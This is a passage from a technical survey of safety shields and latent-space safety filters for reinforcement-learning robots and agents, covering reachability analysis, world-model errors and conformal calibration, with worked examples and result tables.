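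Simulating the task policy thus requires a third premise, in addition to the two that were enough for the lowest risk. The policy must choose each action with the same probability in all the states that the abstraction merges. Under this premise, the next abstract state has the distribution

$$\sum_a \pi(a|g(s))\, \bar{P}(\bar{s}'|g(s),a),$$

which depends only on the current abstract state. A policy trained for reward will rarely meet the premise, because it has to respond to things like goals and parcels. In Safety Gym, the positions of the hazards and the robot's own motion may be enough to work out whether the robot can still stop in time. To predict where the task policy will drive, the model also needs the position of the goal.

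Simulating the task policy can also make AMBS too cautious. In the example, AMBS would block "left" because the robot would walk into the drop under the task policy if the shield didn't intervene. But the shield checks every step, so it could let the robot move to cell 2 and turn it round there, with a risk of only 1%. AMBS can also be not cautious enough, because it hands control to the backup policy without first simulating whether that policy can avoid the accident.

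### RECREG and checks that rely on the backup policy

*RECREG* (Goodall and Belardinelli, 2026) changes the shield's rollouts so that they begin with the action the task policy has proposed and continue with the backup policy. Because the shield already has the proposed action, its model does not have to predict the task policy. It does have to predict the backup policy, but the safest policy needs only the safety-relevant variables. In the version for images, the backup policy is a network that receives the whole latent state, so it may still respond to irrelevant details.

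At step $t$, the shield allows action $a$ if the risk of taking $a$ and then following the backup policy is below a budget $\epsilon_t$. The budgets add up to at most $\epsilon$, the permitted risk for the whole episode. For an episode of $T$ steps, the simplest choice is $\epsilon/T$ for each step. The total risk then provably stays within $\epsilon$, as long as the backup policy's risk at the start is below $\epsilon$.

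The true risk can be up to twice the theorem's limit. The proof assumes that every earlier step stayed within its budget, but the backup policy may have to exceed the budget when no action is safe enough. Suppose $\epsilon$ is 5% and every action at the first step carries a 4.9% risk. The first budget is 0.05%, so the shield rejects the task policy's action, but the backup policy's action is just as risky. If the robot survives, the second budget is 4.95%, so the shield lets the task policy take another 4.9% risk even though a harmless action is available. The total risk is 9.6%. The correct limit is the backup policy's initial risk plus the sum of the budgets, so the guarantee holds if that initial risk is zero.

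RECREG also handles rules that depend on history, such as "return to the surface within 30 steps of picking up a diver". In small environments, it combines the state with an automaton that tracks the rule, as classical shields do. It can calculate risks from known transition probabilities, from counts of observed transitions, or from a value function learned without a model. When the shield rejects an action, training sets the action's value to zero. If rewards are never negative, as the convergence proof assumes, the task policy learns to prefer permitted actions. With negative rewards, a value of zero can make a rejected action look better than every permitted one. One of the small environments Goodall and Belardinelli used for testing, a media-streaming task, has negative rewards.

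The analysis of learned transition counts includes the bound missing from the AMBS proof, namely that the distributions of whole paths differ by at most $\alpha n$ after $n$ steps. A later proof averages over time again and loses the same factor of two. The shield's safety margin is large enough to cover the error if it calculates the risk in its model exactly, but too small for the proof to hold if it samples rollouts.

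In tests on small environments, with ten runs each, RECREG reached the required safety probability in almost every case, and most exceptions had large state spaces. With known transition probabilities, it earned more reward than ProbShield on all four tasks. ProbShield is an earlier method by Hamel-De le Court and colleagues that divides a risk budget among possible next states. Each method fell slightly short of its required safety on one task, within the margin of error.

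For images, RECREG uses DreamerV3 with a cost head and estimates risk from imagined rollouts. It has no separate automaton in this setting, so the model must learn to track the rule in its latent state. The diver rule requires counting up to 30 steps, and no single game frame shows that count.

Goodall and Belardinelli tested this version on Seaquest with five runs for each of two rules. Under both rules, RECREG earned more reward than AMBS and the Lagrangian agent and kept a low violation rate. The first rule forbids being hit, running out of oxygen and surfacing without a diver. Plain DreamerV3 also rarely broke this rule, because following it is much like playing well. The second rule, about divers, tests the shield better because an agent that plays only for points has less reason to follow it.

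## Safety filters learned by reachability analysis

RECREG simulates its backup policy again for every action it checks. Reachability analysis instead computes in advance, for every state, whether any policy can still avoid failure. A latent safety filter learns this as a function of a world model's latent state, so at run time it only needs to evaluate that function.

### The safety value of a state

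The analysis starts from a failure margin $\ell(s)$, a number that is negative in failure states and zero or positive in all others. For a car that must avoid a pillar, the margin could be the distance to the pillar's surface, counted as negative inside it. The safety value of a state is the lowest margin the agent will ever reach if it follows the policy that keeps this lowest margin as high as possible:

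$$V(s) = \max_\pi \min_{t \ge 0} \ell(s_t).$$

Hamilton–Jacobi reachability analysis, a method used in control engineering, gives each state a safety value. If the value is negative, every policy starting from that state ends in failure. Otherwise, at least one policy avoids failure indefinitely. The states with negative values form the unsafe set, which corresponds to the states outside a classical shield's winning region. Unlike a cost return, the safety value depends only on the worst moment of a trajectory, so any number of safe steps cannot offset a collision.

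If $s'$ is the state that follows action $a$, the value satisfies

$$V(s) = \min\{\ell(s),\ \max_a V(s')\}.$$

Take three states. F is a failure with a margin of −1, and the agent cannot leave it. B has a margin of 1, but every action from B leads to F. A has a margin of 2, and the agent can either stay there or move to B. The values are

$$\begin{aligned}
V(F) &= -1 \\
V(B) &= \min\{1, -1\} = -1 \\
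V(A) &= \min\{2, \max(2, -1)\} = 2.
\end{aligned}$$

Suppose an agent in state A can move to state B, where it has not yet failed but can no longer avoid failing. B belongs to the unsafe set, so a safety filter must block the move. A filter that checked only whether B itself was a failure would allow it.

### Why learning needs a discount

The equation does not fully determine the value of A. If an algorithm starts with the estimate $V(A) = 0$, the right-hand side is $\min\{2, \max(0, -1)\} = 0$, so the estimate never changes. Any number from −1 to 2 would pass the same test. Fisac and colleagues solved this in 2019 with a discounted version:

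$$V(s) = (1-\gamma)\,\ell(s) + \gamma \min\{\ell(s),\ \max_a V(s')\}.$$

This equation has a single solution for any $\gamma$ below 1, and in the example that solution gives $V(A) = 2$. *λ-Reachability* (2026) interprets $\gamma$ as the probability that the episode continues.

Discounting gives distant failures less weight. In the example, $V(B)$ becomes $1 - 2\gamma$. If a failure is inevitable but $k$ steps away, and every state before it has a margin of 1, the value is $1 - 2\gamma^k$. With $\gamma = 0.99$, the value is negative only within 68 steps of the failure, so the filter would classify earlier states as safe. With $\gamma = 0.9999$, the limit is 6,931 steps. *Reachability-Preserving Bellman Operator for the Discounted Reach-Cost Value Function* (2026) points out that some discounted formulations change the meaning of reachability, and this example shows how they can do so.

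### A filter in a world model's latent space

Reachability analysis traditionally requires someone to write down the state, the equations of motion and the failure margin. For a robot lifting an open bag of sweets, the state would have to include the shape of the bag and the position of every sweet. Yet anyone can see from a picture whether the sweets have spilled. Nakamura, Peters and Bajcsy (2025), in *Generalizing Safety Beyond Collision-Avoidance via Latent-Space Reachability Analysis*, used such pictures to define failure and learned the rest from recorded data:

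1. They train a world model on recordings of the robot, including some failures.
2. They label recorded images as safe or failed and train a classifier $\ell_\mu(z)$, which serves as the failure margin of the latent state $z$.
3. They freeze the world model and train a critic for the safety value, together with a backup policy that maximises it, on imagined rollouts.

The loss trains the classifier to give safe images clearly positive scores and images of failures clearly negative ones. It averages over the two groups separately, so failures carry as much weight as safe images even if they are rare. In some experiments the classifier trains together with the world model. In others it trains afterwards and can only use what the latent state already contains.

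Each imagined rollout begins from the latent state of a recorded observation, because an arbitrary latent vector might not correspond to anything in the model's training data. In the car experiment described below, rollouts stop after 25 steps to limit drift. The critic can still learn about later failures, because its training target includes its own estimate for the next state.

At run time, the filter predicts the latent state $\hat{z}'$ that would follow the task policy's action and applies the rule

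$$a = \begin{cases} a_{\text{task}} & \text{if } V(\hat{z}') > \epsilon, \\ a_{\text{backup}} & \text{otherwise.} \end{cases}$$

An exact value function would allow a threshold of zero. Nakamura and colleagues used 0.4 in the simulated manipulation task and 0.3 on a real robot, to leave room for errors.

An RSSM predicts several possible next states, and the value function averages over them. Suppose even the best action from a state has a 10% chance of causing a failure with a margin of −1, and otherwise leads to a state with a value of 1. The first state then has a value of about 0.8, so the filter lets the task policy enter it. With a threshold of 0.4, the filter would allow a risk of up to 30%. Nakamura and colleagues mention that the filter could use the worst of several sampled outcomes instead, which would make it more cautious.

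### A car with a known unsafe set

Nakamura and colleagues measured the filter's accuracy on a problem with a known answer, in which a simulated car has to avoid a round obstacle with a radius of 0.5 m. The car drives at a constant 1 m/s and turns at up to 1.25 radians per second, so its tightest turn has a radius of 0.8 m. A car heading for the middle of the obstacle can therefore no longer avoid it once it is within about half a metre of the edge. The problem has only three state variables (two for position and one for heading), so a standard numerical method can compute the unsafe set on a grid.

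Nakamura and colleagues trained the filter on 2,000 recorded drives with random steering. It received camera images and the car's heading, and the simulator supplied the failure labels. They compared it with a filter trained by the same reinforcement learning method on the true state, dynamics and margin. For the last row of the table, they started each backup policy from 250 states in which the exact solution guarantees the car can stay safe.

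| | Filter with true state | Filter with images |
|---|---|---|
| Unsafe states judged safe | 5% | 1% |
| Safe states judged unsafe | 1% | 3% |
| Starts from which the backup policy stayed safe | 246 of 250 | 240 of 250 |

The image-based filter was slightly more cautious and about as accurate overall, but its backup policy crashed from ten states where a crash was avoidable. A filter can therefore classify a state correctly and still fail to keep the car safe after taking over.

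In another test, the recordings contained no right turns, so the filter did not learn that they were possible. It classified states as unsafe if the car could escape only by turning right, which made it too conservative. Missing data about failures would instead make the filter too permissive.

### Toppling blocks and spilling sweets

The next experiment had no simple geometric margin. A simulated robot arm had to lift a green block from between two red ones without knocking either over, though it could touch, push and tilt them. The task policy was a DreamerV3 agent trained with a reward for lifting and a penalty for toppling. In one recorded failure, the value function became negative at step 14, when the red blocks started to tip, while the classifier detected the fall only at step 28, when they were down.

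Nakamura and colleagues also tested SQRL, which used the same world model and classifier but trained its critic to predict the discounted risk of failure. Each result in the table comes from 50 starting positions.

| Method | Lifted safely | Toppled a block | Did not finish |
|---|---|---|---|
| DreamerV3 alone | 64% | 36% | 0% |
| SQRL, risk limit 0.1 | 68% | 28% | 4% |
| SQRL, risk limit 0.05 | 8% | 22% | 70% |
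| Latent safety filter | 80% | 20% | 0% |

A block toppled in 10 runs with the latent safety filter, compared with 18 with the task policy alone and 14 with SQRL at the looser limit. The difference between 10 and 14 is small enough to be due to chance. Nakamura and colleagues conclude that their filter is less sensitive to its settings than SQRL, but the table gives results for their filter at only one threshold.

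For the real robot, they replaced the RSSM with DINO-WM, a transformer that predicts the features a pretrained image encoder will extract from the next camera images. They recorded 1,300 trajectories: 1,000 with random actions, 150 in which the arm picked up an open bag of Skittles safely, and 150 in which it spilled some. One of them labelled the data in about two and a half hours by marking the frame where the spill began in each recording. The filter needed no other definition of spilling, but the method works only for failures that appear in the observations.

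The filter ran 15 times per second and first corrected a person steering the arm by remote control. It stopped the person from pulling the bag up sharply by its closed end and slowed sideways movements, but did not interfere with a grasp at the open end. It then checked two policies trained by imitation. The weaker policy had learned from demonstrations with a secretly sealed bag, so it often lifted the bag by the wrong end. It spilled sweets in 11 of 15 runs without the filter and in 4 of 15 with it, and three of those four spills were of one Skittle each. The filter did not hinder the stronger policy, which spilled one Skittle in 15 runs with the filter and one in 15 runs without it.

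The filter also worked with Skittles bags of other colours, but it failed to prevent spills from two kinds of M&M's bag. These bags are stiffer, and Nakamura and colleagues suspect that the model recognised them as bags but predicted their movement wrongly.

### Correcting an action instead of replacing it

Switching to the backup policy can prevent a failure but also stop the robot from doing its job. With the bag of sweets, the filter sometimes prevented a spill by never letting the arm lift the bag. Nakamura, Bishop and colleagues (2025), in *How to Train Your Latent Control Barrier Function*, looked for the smallest correction that keeps the robot safe. Leaving out a small allowance for errors, their filter picks the action closest to the task policy's that satisfies

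$$Q(z, a) \ge \alpha\, Q(z, a_{\text{backup}}),$$

where $Q(z, a)$ is the safety value after action $a$ and $\alpha$ is between 0 and 1. If the backup action has a value of 0.8 and $\alpha = 0.5$, any action with a value of at least 0.4 is acceptable.

This rule needs values that distinguish slightly safer actions from slightly riskier ones. A classifier pushes its scores towards two extremes, so the value function stays flat until just before the danger, then drops suddenly. The critic is also inaccurate for the task policy's actions, because it has trained almost entirely on the backup policy's behaviour. The improved version, LatentCBF, penalises steep changes in the classifier's score and trains the critic on actions from both policies. On the real robot, it raised the share of runs that completed the task safely from 38% to 80%.

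A theorem behind LatentCBF limits how steep the value function can be, given the steepness of the margin. Under the theorem's assumptions, a smooth margin is therefore enough for a smooth value function. The paper concludes that a smooth margin is necessary, which the proof does not show.

### AnySafe: a constraint given as an image

All these filters have a fixed definition of failure, and changing it means training a new value function. Agrawal, Seo and colleagues (2025), in *AnySafe*, trained one filter that accepts a new constraint at run time. The user supplies an image of an outcome to avoid, such as sweets lying in a particular part of a table. The world model encodes it as $z_c$, and the margin measures how different the current latent state $z$ is from it:

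$$\ell(z; z_c) = -\cos(\tilde{z}, \tilde{z}_c).$$

The cosine measures similarity and equals 1 for vectors pointing in the same direction. The tildes mark the output of the failure projector, a small network that learns from labelled pairs of images to keep the features that make two situations similar. During training, AnySafe picks recorded images at random as constraints and learns one value function $V(z; z_c)$ for all of them.

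A user also has to decide how close is too close. AnySafe sets this threshold by conformal prediction, a statistical method, using held-out labelled pairs of similar images. The filter then recognises a new pair of this kind with at least a chosen probability. This guarantee covers recognising failures but not the learned value function, which has errors of its own. If the value function were exact, changing the threshold would have the same effect as retraining with a different margin.

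Agrawal and colleagues tested AnySafe on a similar car task, with 50 images of places the car should avoid. The other filters marked "fixed" in the table handled only an obstacle in the centre.

| Filter | Unsafe states judged safe | Starts from which the backup policy stayed safe |
|---|---|---|
| True state, fixed constraint | 3.0% | 96.0% |
| True state, any constraint | 5.0% | 98.8% |
| Latent state, fixed constraint, classifier | 4.1% | 90.8% |
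| Latent state, fixed constraint, similarity | 8.0% | 90.4% |
| AnySafe | 8.2% | 92.4% |
| AnySafe without the projector | 48.0% | 83.6% |

Agrawal and colleagues describe AnySafe as performing comparably to a fixed filter, but it missed twice as many unsafe states as the fixed filter that used a classifier. The fixed filter that used similarity missed almost as many as AnySafe, so most of the additional misses seem to come from replacing the classifier with similarity, not from supporting many constraints.

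The projector was trained on the car's true positions, so it compared images by position alone. The designer had already chosen the safety-relevant variable, and the user's image only specified which position to avoid. When Agrawal and colleagues gave the value function only the projector's output, the backup policy's success rate fell from 92.4% to 50.4%. The projector had discarded the car's heading, which does not affect whether the car is in the forbidden area but does affect whether it can still stay out. This violates the second premise for a sufficient abstraction, that the retained variables must predict their own future.

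Calibration worked as intended in the car task, without retraining the value function. With thresholds calibrated for distances of 0.3, 0.4 and 0.5 m, plus a small extra margin, the car's closest approach averaged 0.38, 0.48 and 0.57 m, respectively.

Agrawal and colleagues tested AnySafe on a real robot arm that swept chocolates across a table with a brush. They replayed 30 recorded sweeps towards forbidden regions with the filter on, and report that the chocolates came too close less than 2% of the time. They also trained three fixed filters, each for a different region. When the forbidden region lay between two of those regions, AnySafe recognised the danger but none of the fixed filters did. AnySafe works only with constraint images of kinds the world model saw in training, and its projector needs detailed labels. *Towards General Language-Conditioned Latent Safety Filters* (2026) lets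 the user specify the constraint in words instead of images.

### Latent Q-Barrier Shielding: checking the remaining budget

A learned critic can also enforce a cost budget. Kwon, Moeini and colleagues (2026), in *Latent Q-Barrier Shielding for Safe In-Context Reinforcement Learning*, developed such a shield for agents that adapt to a new task from their history of observations, rewards and costs, without changing their weights. The shield calculates

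$$b(z, a) = B_t - \max_i Q^C_i(z, a),$$

where $B_t$ is the part of the episode's budget that the agent has not yet spent and each critic $Q^C_i$ estimates the future cost after action $a$. Taking the highest estimate reduces the risk of underestimating cost. A negative result means that the agent would probably overspend. The shield does not check whether a failure is still avoidable, so it is not a form of reachability analysis.

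The method trains a latent dynamics model only to shape the latent state. Learning to predict the next latent state, reward and cost helps the encoder keep information that the critics need. At run time, the shield uses only the critics and does not simulate future states with the dynamics model.

By default, the shield makes actions that would exceed the safety budget less likely but doesn't forbid them. For continuous actions, it samples eight candidates from the task policy and gives each a weight of 1 if its predicted cost fits the remaining budget and $e^{b}$ if it doesn't, where $b$ is the remaining budget minus the predicted cost. For example, if the remaining budget is 3 and three candidates have predicted costs of 2, 4 and 6, their weights are 1, 0.37 and 0.05, so the agent picks an action that exceeds the budget 29% of the time. A stricter version removes such actions, but if no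 candidate fits the budget, it chooses the one with the lowest predicted cost.

Kwon and colleagues added the shield to SCARED, an agent already trained to respect a budget. The table shows how the shield changed SCARED's results, averaged over a range of budgets. In the first three tasks, the agent cannot see the goals or obstacles and must find them from experience, and in the last two the target speed varies.

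| Task | Change in reward | Change in cost |
|---|---|---|
| Dark room | +54.4% | −44.1% |
| Point robot | +36.3% | −2.1% |
| Car robot | +10.1% | −1.0% |
| Ant | +31.0% | −74.2% |
| Half-cheetah | −39.1% | −81.3% |

The shield increased reward in four tasks but barely reduced cost for the point and car robots. With both robots, the shielded agent had higher costs than SCARED in its first episodes. On half-cheetah it became too cautious, perhaps because the latent dynamics model had its largest prediction errors there. The agent also exceeded very small cost budgets, where a slight error in the critics is enough to cause a violation.

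In the same paper, Kwon and colleagues prove that the margin $b$ can shrink in one step by at most the sum of the critics' error and the latent prediction error. They state that this does not certify the safety of the running system, since the default shield may choose actions with a negative margin.

### Filters compared with rollout shields

A latent safety filter does most of its computing during training, whereas a rollout shield such as AMBS simulates many futures at every step.

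| | AMBS | Latent safety filter |
|---|---|---|
| Horizon | 30 steps | No fixed limit, but discounting weakens distant failures |
| Computing for each decision | 512 rollouts of 15 steps | One predicted step and one value |
| Assumed behaviour after the proposed action | The task policy continues | The backup policy takes over |
| Guarantee | A bound on risk over the horizon, if the model is accurate enough | None from the learned value alone |

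AMBS needs 7,680 latent steps for each decision, while the filter needs one. The difference in computing time is proportionally smaller because a graphics processor can run many rollouts in parallel. The filter has a longer horizon, but it gives engineers a single number instead of a rollout they can inspect, and that number may rest on a long chain of the critic's own estimates.

Like RECREG, the filter does not have to predict the task policy, so the same filter could correct a person and two different robot policies. In principle, it also needs only the safety-relevant variables, because the induction used for the lowest risk also applies to safety values if the abstraction preserves the failure margin and predicts its own next state. The task policy still matters in practice, because the critic can be inaccurate for the policy's actions if the training data contain too few of them.

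The filter handles a change in the task policy more easily than a shield that relies only on rollouts and a failure classifier, but such a shield is easier to adapt to a new safety rule. The shield needs only a new classifier, while the filter also needs a new value function unless it was trained for many constraints, as AnySafe was. AMBS lacks the shield's advantage because its safety critics are also specific to one rule. Nakamura and colleagues did not compare their filter with a rollout shield, so their results do not show which approach blocks fewer safe actions.

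### What a learned value function can certify

If a safety value is exact and computed from a correct model, a non-negative value proves that the corresponding policy avoids failure forever. A learned value function only approximates the exact value and does not guarantee safety by itself. The world model, classifier, critic and backup policy can each be wrong, and Nakamura and colleagues acknowledge that their filter has no formal assurances. *When World Models Lie* (2026) deals with filters whose model predicts the wrong future.

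Tests on held-out data can provide a weaker, statistical guarantee. *Measuring the Conservatism of Latent Safety Filters for World Models* (Mootz, Amani and Akhavian, 2026) defines a hazard as an action after which the backup policy can no longer bring the system to a known safe region without a failure. A learned score rates how dangerous each action is. To limit the chance of accepting a hazard to 5%, an engineer could score 99 held-out hazards and refuse every new action that scores at least as high as the fifth-lowest of them. The 5% limit holds even if the score is poor, but the filter will then usually block more safe actions.

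The guarantee requires new hazards to come from the same distribution as the held-out ones, which may no longer be true if the task policy or environment changes. It also requires a backup policy that reliably keeps the system recoverable. The 5% applies to each hazard, so the risk over a whole episode can be much higher.

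## When the model's predictions are wrong

A shield depends on accurate predictions. The theorem behind AMBS assumes that the model's error is tiny in every state, which nobody can verify for a robot with a camera. Newer methods measure the model's errors and use them to set safety margins. How well this works depends on where the errors come from.

### Four sources of error

Small errors accumulate over a rollout because each prediction becomes the input for the next. If a model adds 1 mm of error to an object's predicted position at every step, and the errors simply add up, the prediction is 30 mm off after 30 steps. If the motion also magnifies existing errors by 10% per step, as it might when a block starts to tip, the prediction is 164 mm off. *JEPA-Shield* (Kim, Yuceel and colleagues, 2026) used LeWorldModel to steer simulated vehicles towards goal images. The vehicles reached at least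 97% of goals about 1 m away but at most 21% of goals 4 m away. Accumulated error probably explains part of the drop, although the longer tests also used different routes.

Training can reduce this problem. In *Pixels to Proofs*, Nath, Srinivasan and colleagues (2026) train their model on rollouts of several steps, feeding each prediction back into the model. When they trained it on single steps instead, the success rate on a robot-arm task fell from 83.5% to 24.5%.

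A model can also encounter states unlike anything in its training data. Seo, Nakamura and Bajcsy (2025), in *Uncertainty-aware Latent Safety Filters for Avoiding Out-of-Distribution Failures*, describe a model of a car that was trained without data on one forbidden area. When they simulated a drive into that area, the model predicted that the car would suddenly reappear in a safe place.

Planners make errors worse because they pick the actions with the best predictions. Suppose 1,000 action sequences are equally good, and the model's estimates of their value have independent, normally distributed errors with a standard deviation of 1. The highest estimate will be about 3.2 too high on average, even if the estimates are unbiased. A backup policy trained inside a model can have the same problem. In one experiment by Seo and colleagues, the backup policy proposed unfamiliar actions because the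 model overestimated their safety.

Finally, some outcomes are random, at least given what the robot can observe. *Modeling Latent Disturbances for Robust Decision-Making in World Models* (Seo and Bajcsy, 2026) gives the example of a robot sliding a fried egg from a spatula onto a plate. The same movement may serve the egg properly or flip it over, depending on the egg's mass and the oil on the spatula, neither of which the robot can observe.

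With enough data from every state and action the robot might try, a sufficiently large model can learn accurate one-step predictions. Little error then accumulates, the robot enters no unfamiliar states, and the planner has no overrated actions to pick. More data from the same few situations would not have this effect. Even unlimited data can only show the model how often the egg flips. If it flips three times in ten, a perfect model predicts a 30% chance and can't do better without a new measurement, such as the amount of oil.

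### Learning about danger without causing it

As with latent shielding, a shield that prevents failures also deprives the model of examples of danger to learn from. Such examples are scarce even without a shield. Seo and colleagues recorded 720 attempts by a robot arm at the block-stacking game Jenga: 480 successes, 150 random movements without contact and 90 failures. Those 90 failures can cover only a small fraction of the ways a tower can fall.

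Nath and colleagues avoid the need for accidents by placing simulated objects in forbidden positions and training a classifier on the images. The classifier learns what a violation looks like, but the images don't show the world model which actions lead to one. With real robots, researchers stage failures using objects such as sweets and tomatoes, but they can't do this when the failure is hitting a person.

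Another approach is to treat any situation the model knows too little about as dangerous. This requires a measure of the model's ignorance.

### Disagreement within an ensemble

Epistemic uncertainty comes from a lack of knowledge, and more data can reduce it. Aleatoric uncertainty comes from randomness in the world. A common way to estimate epistemic uncertainty is to train an ensemble, which is several networks trained on the same data from different random starting weights. The networks converge on similar predictions where there is plenty of data, but their predictions tend to differ where there is little. LAMBDA's sampled models serve a similar purpose.

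In Seo and colleagues' ensemble, each of $K$ networks $f_k$ predicts a normal distribution for the next latent state from the current latent state $z$ and action $a$. The uncertainty score is

$$u = H\Big(\frac{1}{K}\sum_k f_k\Big) - \frac{1}{K}\sum_k H(f_k), \qquad H(p) = -\ln \int p(x)^2\,dx,$$

where $H$ is a form of entropy, which measures how spread out a distribution is. The first term is the entropy of the combined predictions, and the second is the average entropy of the individual ones. If all the networks predict the same wide distribution, the two terms cancel. The score therefore ignores randomness that the networks agree on.

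For two networks whose predictions have the same standard deviation $\sigma$ and means a distance $d$ apart, the score in one dimension is $\ln\big(2/(1+e^{-d^2/4\sigma^2})\big)$. If the means are 20 cm apart and $\sigma$ is 10 cm, the score is 0.38. If $\sigma$ is 1 m, the score falls to 0.005, because the gap between the means is small compared with the randomness both networks predict.

### Setting thresholds by conformal prediction

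Using such a score in a filter requires a threshold, and conformal prediction is a way to choose one from held-out data. It takes the scores of $n$ held-out examples, where a score may be a prediction error or any other number that is higher when things are worse. For a permitted miss rate $\alpha$, it sets the threshold $q$ to the $k$-th smallest score, with

$$k = \lceil (n+1)(1-\alpha) \rceil.$$

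The brackets mean rounding up. The score of a new example is then at most $q$ with probability at least $1-\alpha$.

Suppose a model's errors on nine held-out drives are 1, 2, 3, 4, 5, 6, 8, 11 and 15 cm. With $\alpha = 0.2$, $k$ is 8 and the threshold is 11 cm. With $\alpha = 0.1$, the threshold is 15 cm. With $\alpha = 0.05$, $k$ is 10, but there are only nine errors, so the threshold is infinite. A finite threshold for a 5% miss rate requires at least 19 held-out drives.

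The guarantee depends on exchangeability, meaning that every ordering of the old and new errors is equally likely. The new error is therefore equally likely to have any rank among the ten, so it has an 80% chance of being one of the eight smallest. The guarantee holds however bad the model is, but a very bad model will have a large threshold.

Most methods calculate one score per trajectory because independent drives under the same conditions are exchangeable, but successive steps of one drive are not, since each depends on the one before. The guarantee is an average over situations, so a margin that holds in 95% of all drives might hold in 99% of those on open ground and far fewer of those close to obstacles.

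### Treating uncertain regions as failures

Seo and colleagues combine the ensemble score with a latent safety filter in a method called UNISafe. They replace the failure margin $\ell(z)$ with

$$\tilde{\ell}(z, u) = \min\{\ell(z),\ \kappa(\epsilon - u)\},$$

where $\epsilon$ is the uncertainty threshold and $\kappa$ is a positive constant. The new margin is negative if the classifier detects a failure or if the uncertainty exceeds $\epsilon$. The safety value and backup policy then train as before. The filter therefore also keeps the robot away from states in which it could no longer avoid an uncertain region.

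Conformal prediction is used to calibrate the threshold $\epsilon$ on held-out trajectories like those in the training data. This limits how often the filter flags a familiar transition as unfamiliar, but doesn't guarantee that unfamiliar transitions will score above $\epsilon$.

In the first test, a simulated car had to stay out of two strips at the edges of its area. The training data consisted of 1,000 drives that never entered the strips. The filter still detected 95% of unsafe states and misclassified only 7% of safe states. Raising the calibrated threshold by 0.3 reduced its detection rate to 43%. A method that checked only the familiarity of the predicted latent state detected 56% of unsafe states, because a model can map an unfamiliar situation onto a familiar latent state, as with the car that jumped to safety.

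In the second test, a simulated robot arm had to pull the middle block from a stack of three and leave the top block resting on the bottom one. Seo and colleagues ran each filter from 1,000 starting positions with the same DreamerV3 task policy.

| Filter | Safe success | Failure | Not finished | Share filtered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 58% | 41% | 1% | 0% |
| Latent safety filter | 68% | 30% | 1% | 7% |
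| Uncertainty filter trained only on successes | 71% | 28% | 1% | 14% |
| UNISafe with total ensemble variance | 54% | 18% | 28% | 51% |
| UNISafe with the score above | 72% | 20% | 8% | 38% |

Compared with the ordinary latent safety filter, UNISafe reduced failures by 10 percentage points but intervened about five times as often. Many attempts that would have failed were instead left unfinished. The filter trained only on successes could recognize failures only as unfamiliar, and it prevented fewer of them, so examples of failure were still useful for training.

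Seo and colleagues also tested UNISafe on the real Jenga tower by replaying 50 recorded attempts that had ended in a collapse. The tower fell less often with UNISafe than with the ordinary filter. Seo and colleagues caution that a prediction can be wrong even in familiar situations, and that an ensemble separate from the world model may not reflect the world model's uncertainty.

### When the ensemble agrees and is wrong

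In *When World Models Lie*, Cao and Bansal trained a world model on 1,500 simulated drives, then added a slippery zone in which the car moves 1.5 times as fast. The ensemble's score hardly changed, and the car hit an obstacle. All the networks had learned from drives at normal speed, so they made the same wrong prediction.

The car also crashed with ACoFi, an earlier filter that adapts its threshold by comparing the safety critic's estimate with the critic's training target. The estimate and the target both depended on the same faulty world model, so comparing them did not reveal the model's errors.

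Cao and Bansal instead measure the error directly. At every step, they compare the predicted latent state $\hat{z}_t$ with the latent state $z_t$ that the model infers from the new image:

$$e_t = \|z_t - \hat{z}_t\|.$$

From the errors so far, their filter estimates how far off the next prediction $\hat{z}_{t+1}$ could be. It then uses the lowest safety value within that radius $q$:

$$\bar{V}(\hat{z}_{t+1}) = \min_{\|z - \hat{z}_{t+1}\| \le q} V(z).$$

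A large error does not trigger an intervention if all the states within the radius are safe, but the backup policy takes over earlier if some are dangerous.

The radius comes from adaptive conformal inference, which changes the miss rate after each step:

$$\alpha_{t+1} = \alpha_t + \beta(\alpha - \text{err}_t).$$

Here $\text{err}_t$ is 1 if the latest error exceeded the radius (a miss) and 0 otherwise (a hit). With the published settings of $\alpha = 0.2$ and $\beta = 0.05$, a miss lowers $\alpha_t$ by 0.04, which widens the radius, and a hit raises it by 0.01. These changes balance when one step in five is a miss. Errors on held-out trajectories set an upper limit on the radius, so that the filter does not include latent states with no physical meaning.

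Cao and Bansal prove that, with probability at least $1-\alpha_{\text{cal}}$, the share of steps with an error outside the radius is at most

$$\alpha + \alpha_{\text{traj}} + \frac{\max(\alpha, 1-\alpha) + \beta}{T\beta}$$

in an episode of $T$ steps, where $\alpha_{\text{traj}}$ and $\alpha_{\text{cal}}$ are the tolerances used to set the upper limit. This is a weak guarantee. With their simulation settings and 100 steps, it allows 47% of the errors to fall outside the radius. It also limits the prediction errors that the radius misses, not the number of accidents.

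The experiments are more encouraging. In one, a real robot arm threw a tomato from a dustpan into a bin. The researchers replayed recorded throws with four filters, for 480 runs in all. When they gave the model outdated camera images, their own filter prevented twice as many failures as the best of the others. An outdated image looks normal, so the ensemble again gave little warning.

In a simulated task, the arm had to place a globe on a shelf without knocking over a vase. When the model's time step was changed or its images were delayed, UNISafe had the fewest failures but often stalled because it kept classifying its situation as unfamiliar. Cao and Bansal's filter completed the task most often.

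Their filter can respond only after an error has appeared, which may be too late if the first error leads straight to an accident. It also can't detect an error in a variable that the latent state leaves out, since that variable is missing from both sides of the comparison.

### Planning for the worst plausible outcome

An ordinary latent safety filter averages over the possible next states, so a small chance of disaster may have little effect on the safety value. Seo and Bajcsy's method, LUCID, trains the filter against an adversary that chooses the worst plausible outcome. The adversary is a network that shifts the world model's predictions, and the safety value becomes

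$$V(z) = \min\Big\{\ell(z),\ \max_a \min_{f' \in \mathcal{F}(z,a)} \mathbb{E}_{z' \sim f'}[V(z')]\Big\},$$

where $\mathcal{F}(z,a)$ is the set of distributions from which the adversary may choose.

This set must include real dangers but exclude impossible ones, such as an egg leaping off the spatula by itself. LUCID requires each distribution to keep its KL divergence from the world model's prediction below a limit and to give little probability to latent states that look unlike the training data. It uses conformal prediction to set both thresholds. For the KL limit, the scores are the divergences between posterior and prior on held-out trajectories, the same quantity that an RSSM is trained to reduce.

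Seo and Bajcsy first tested LUCID on a car that randomly steers opposite to the command, then on a car pushed off course by random disturbances. They could calculate the correct answer for both. Each cell gives the result for the steering problem, then for the pushes. The last column covers 1,000 runs, half of which would fail under the worst disturbance without a filter.

| Filter | Unsafe states judged safe | Safe states judged unsafe | Failures |
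|---|---|---|---|
| Average outcome | 13.0% / 33.7% | 0.6% / 0.0% | 11.4% / 21.8% |
| Worst of 10 samples | 2.6% / 1.7% | 5.7% / 16.2% | 6.1% / 3.4% |
| LUCID | 4.6% / 6.6% | 3.7% / 2.3% | 3.8% / 2.1% |

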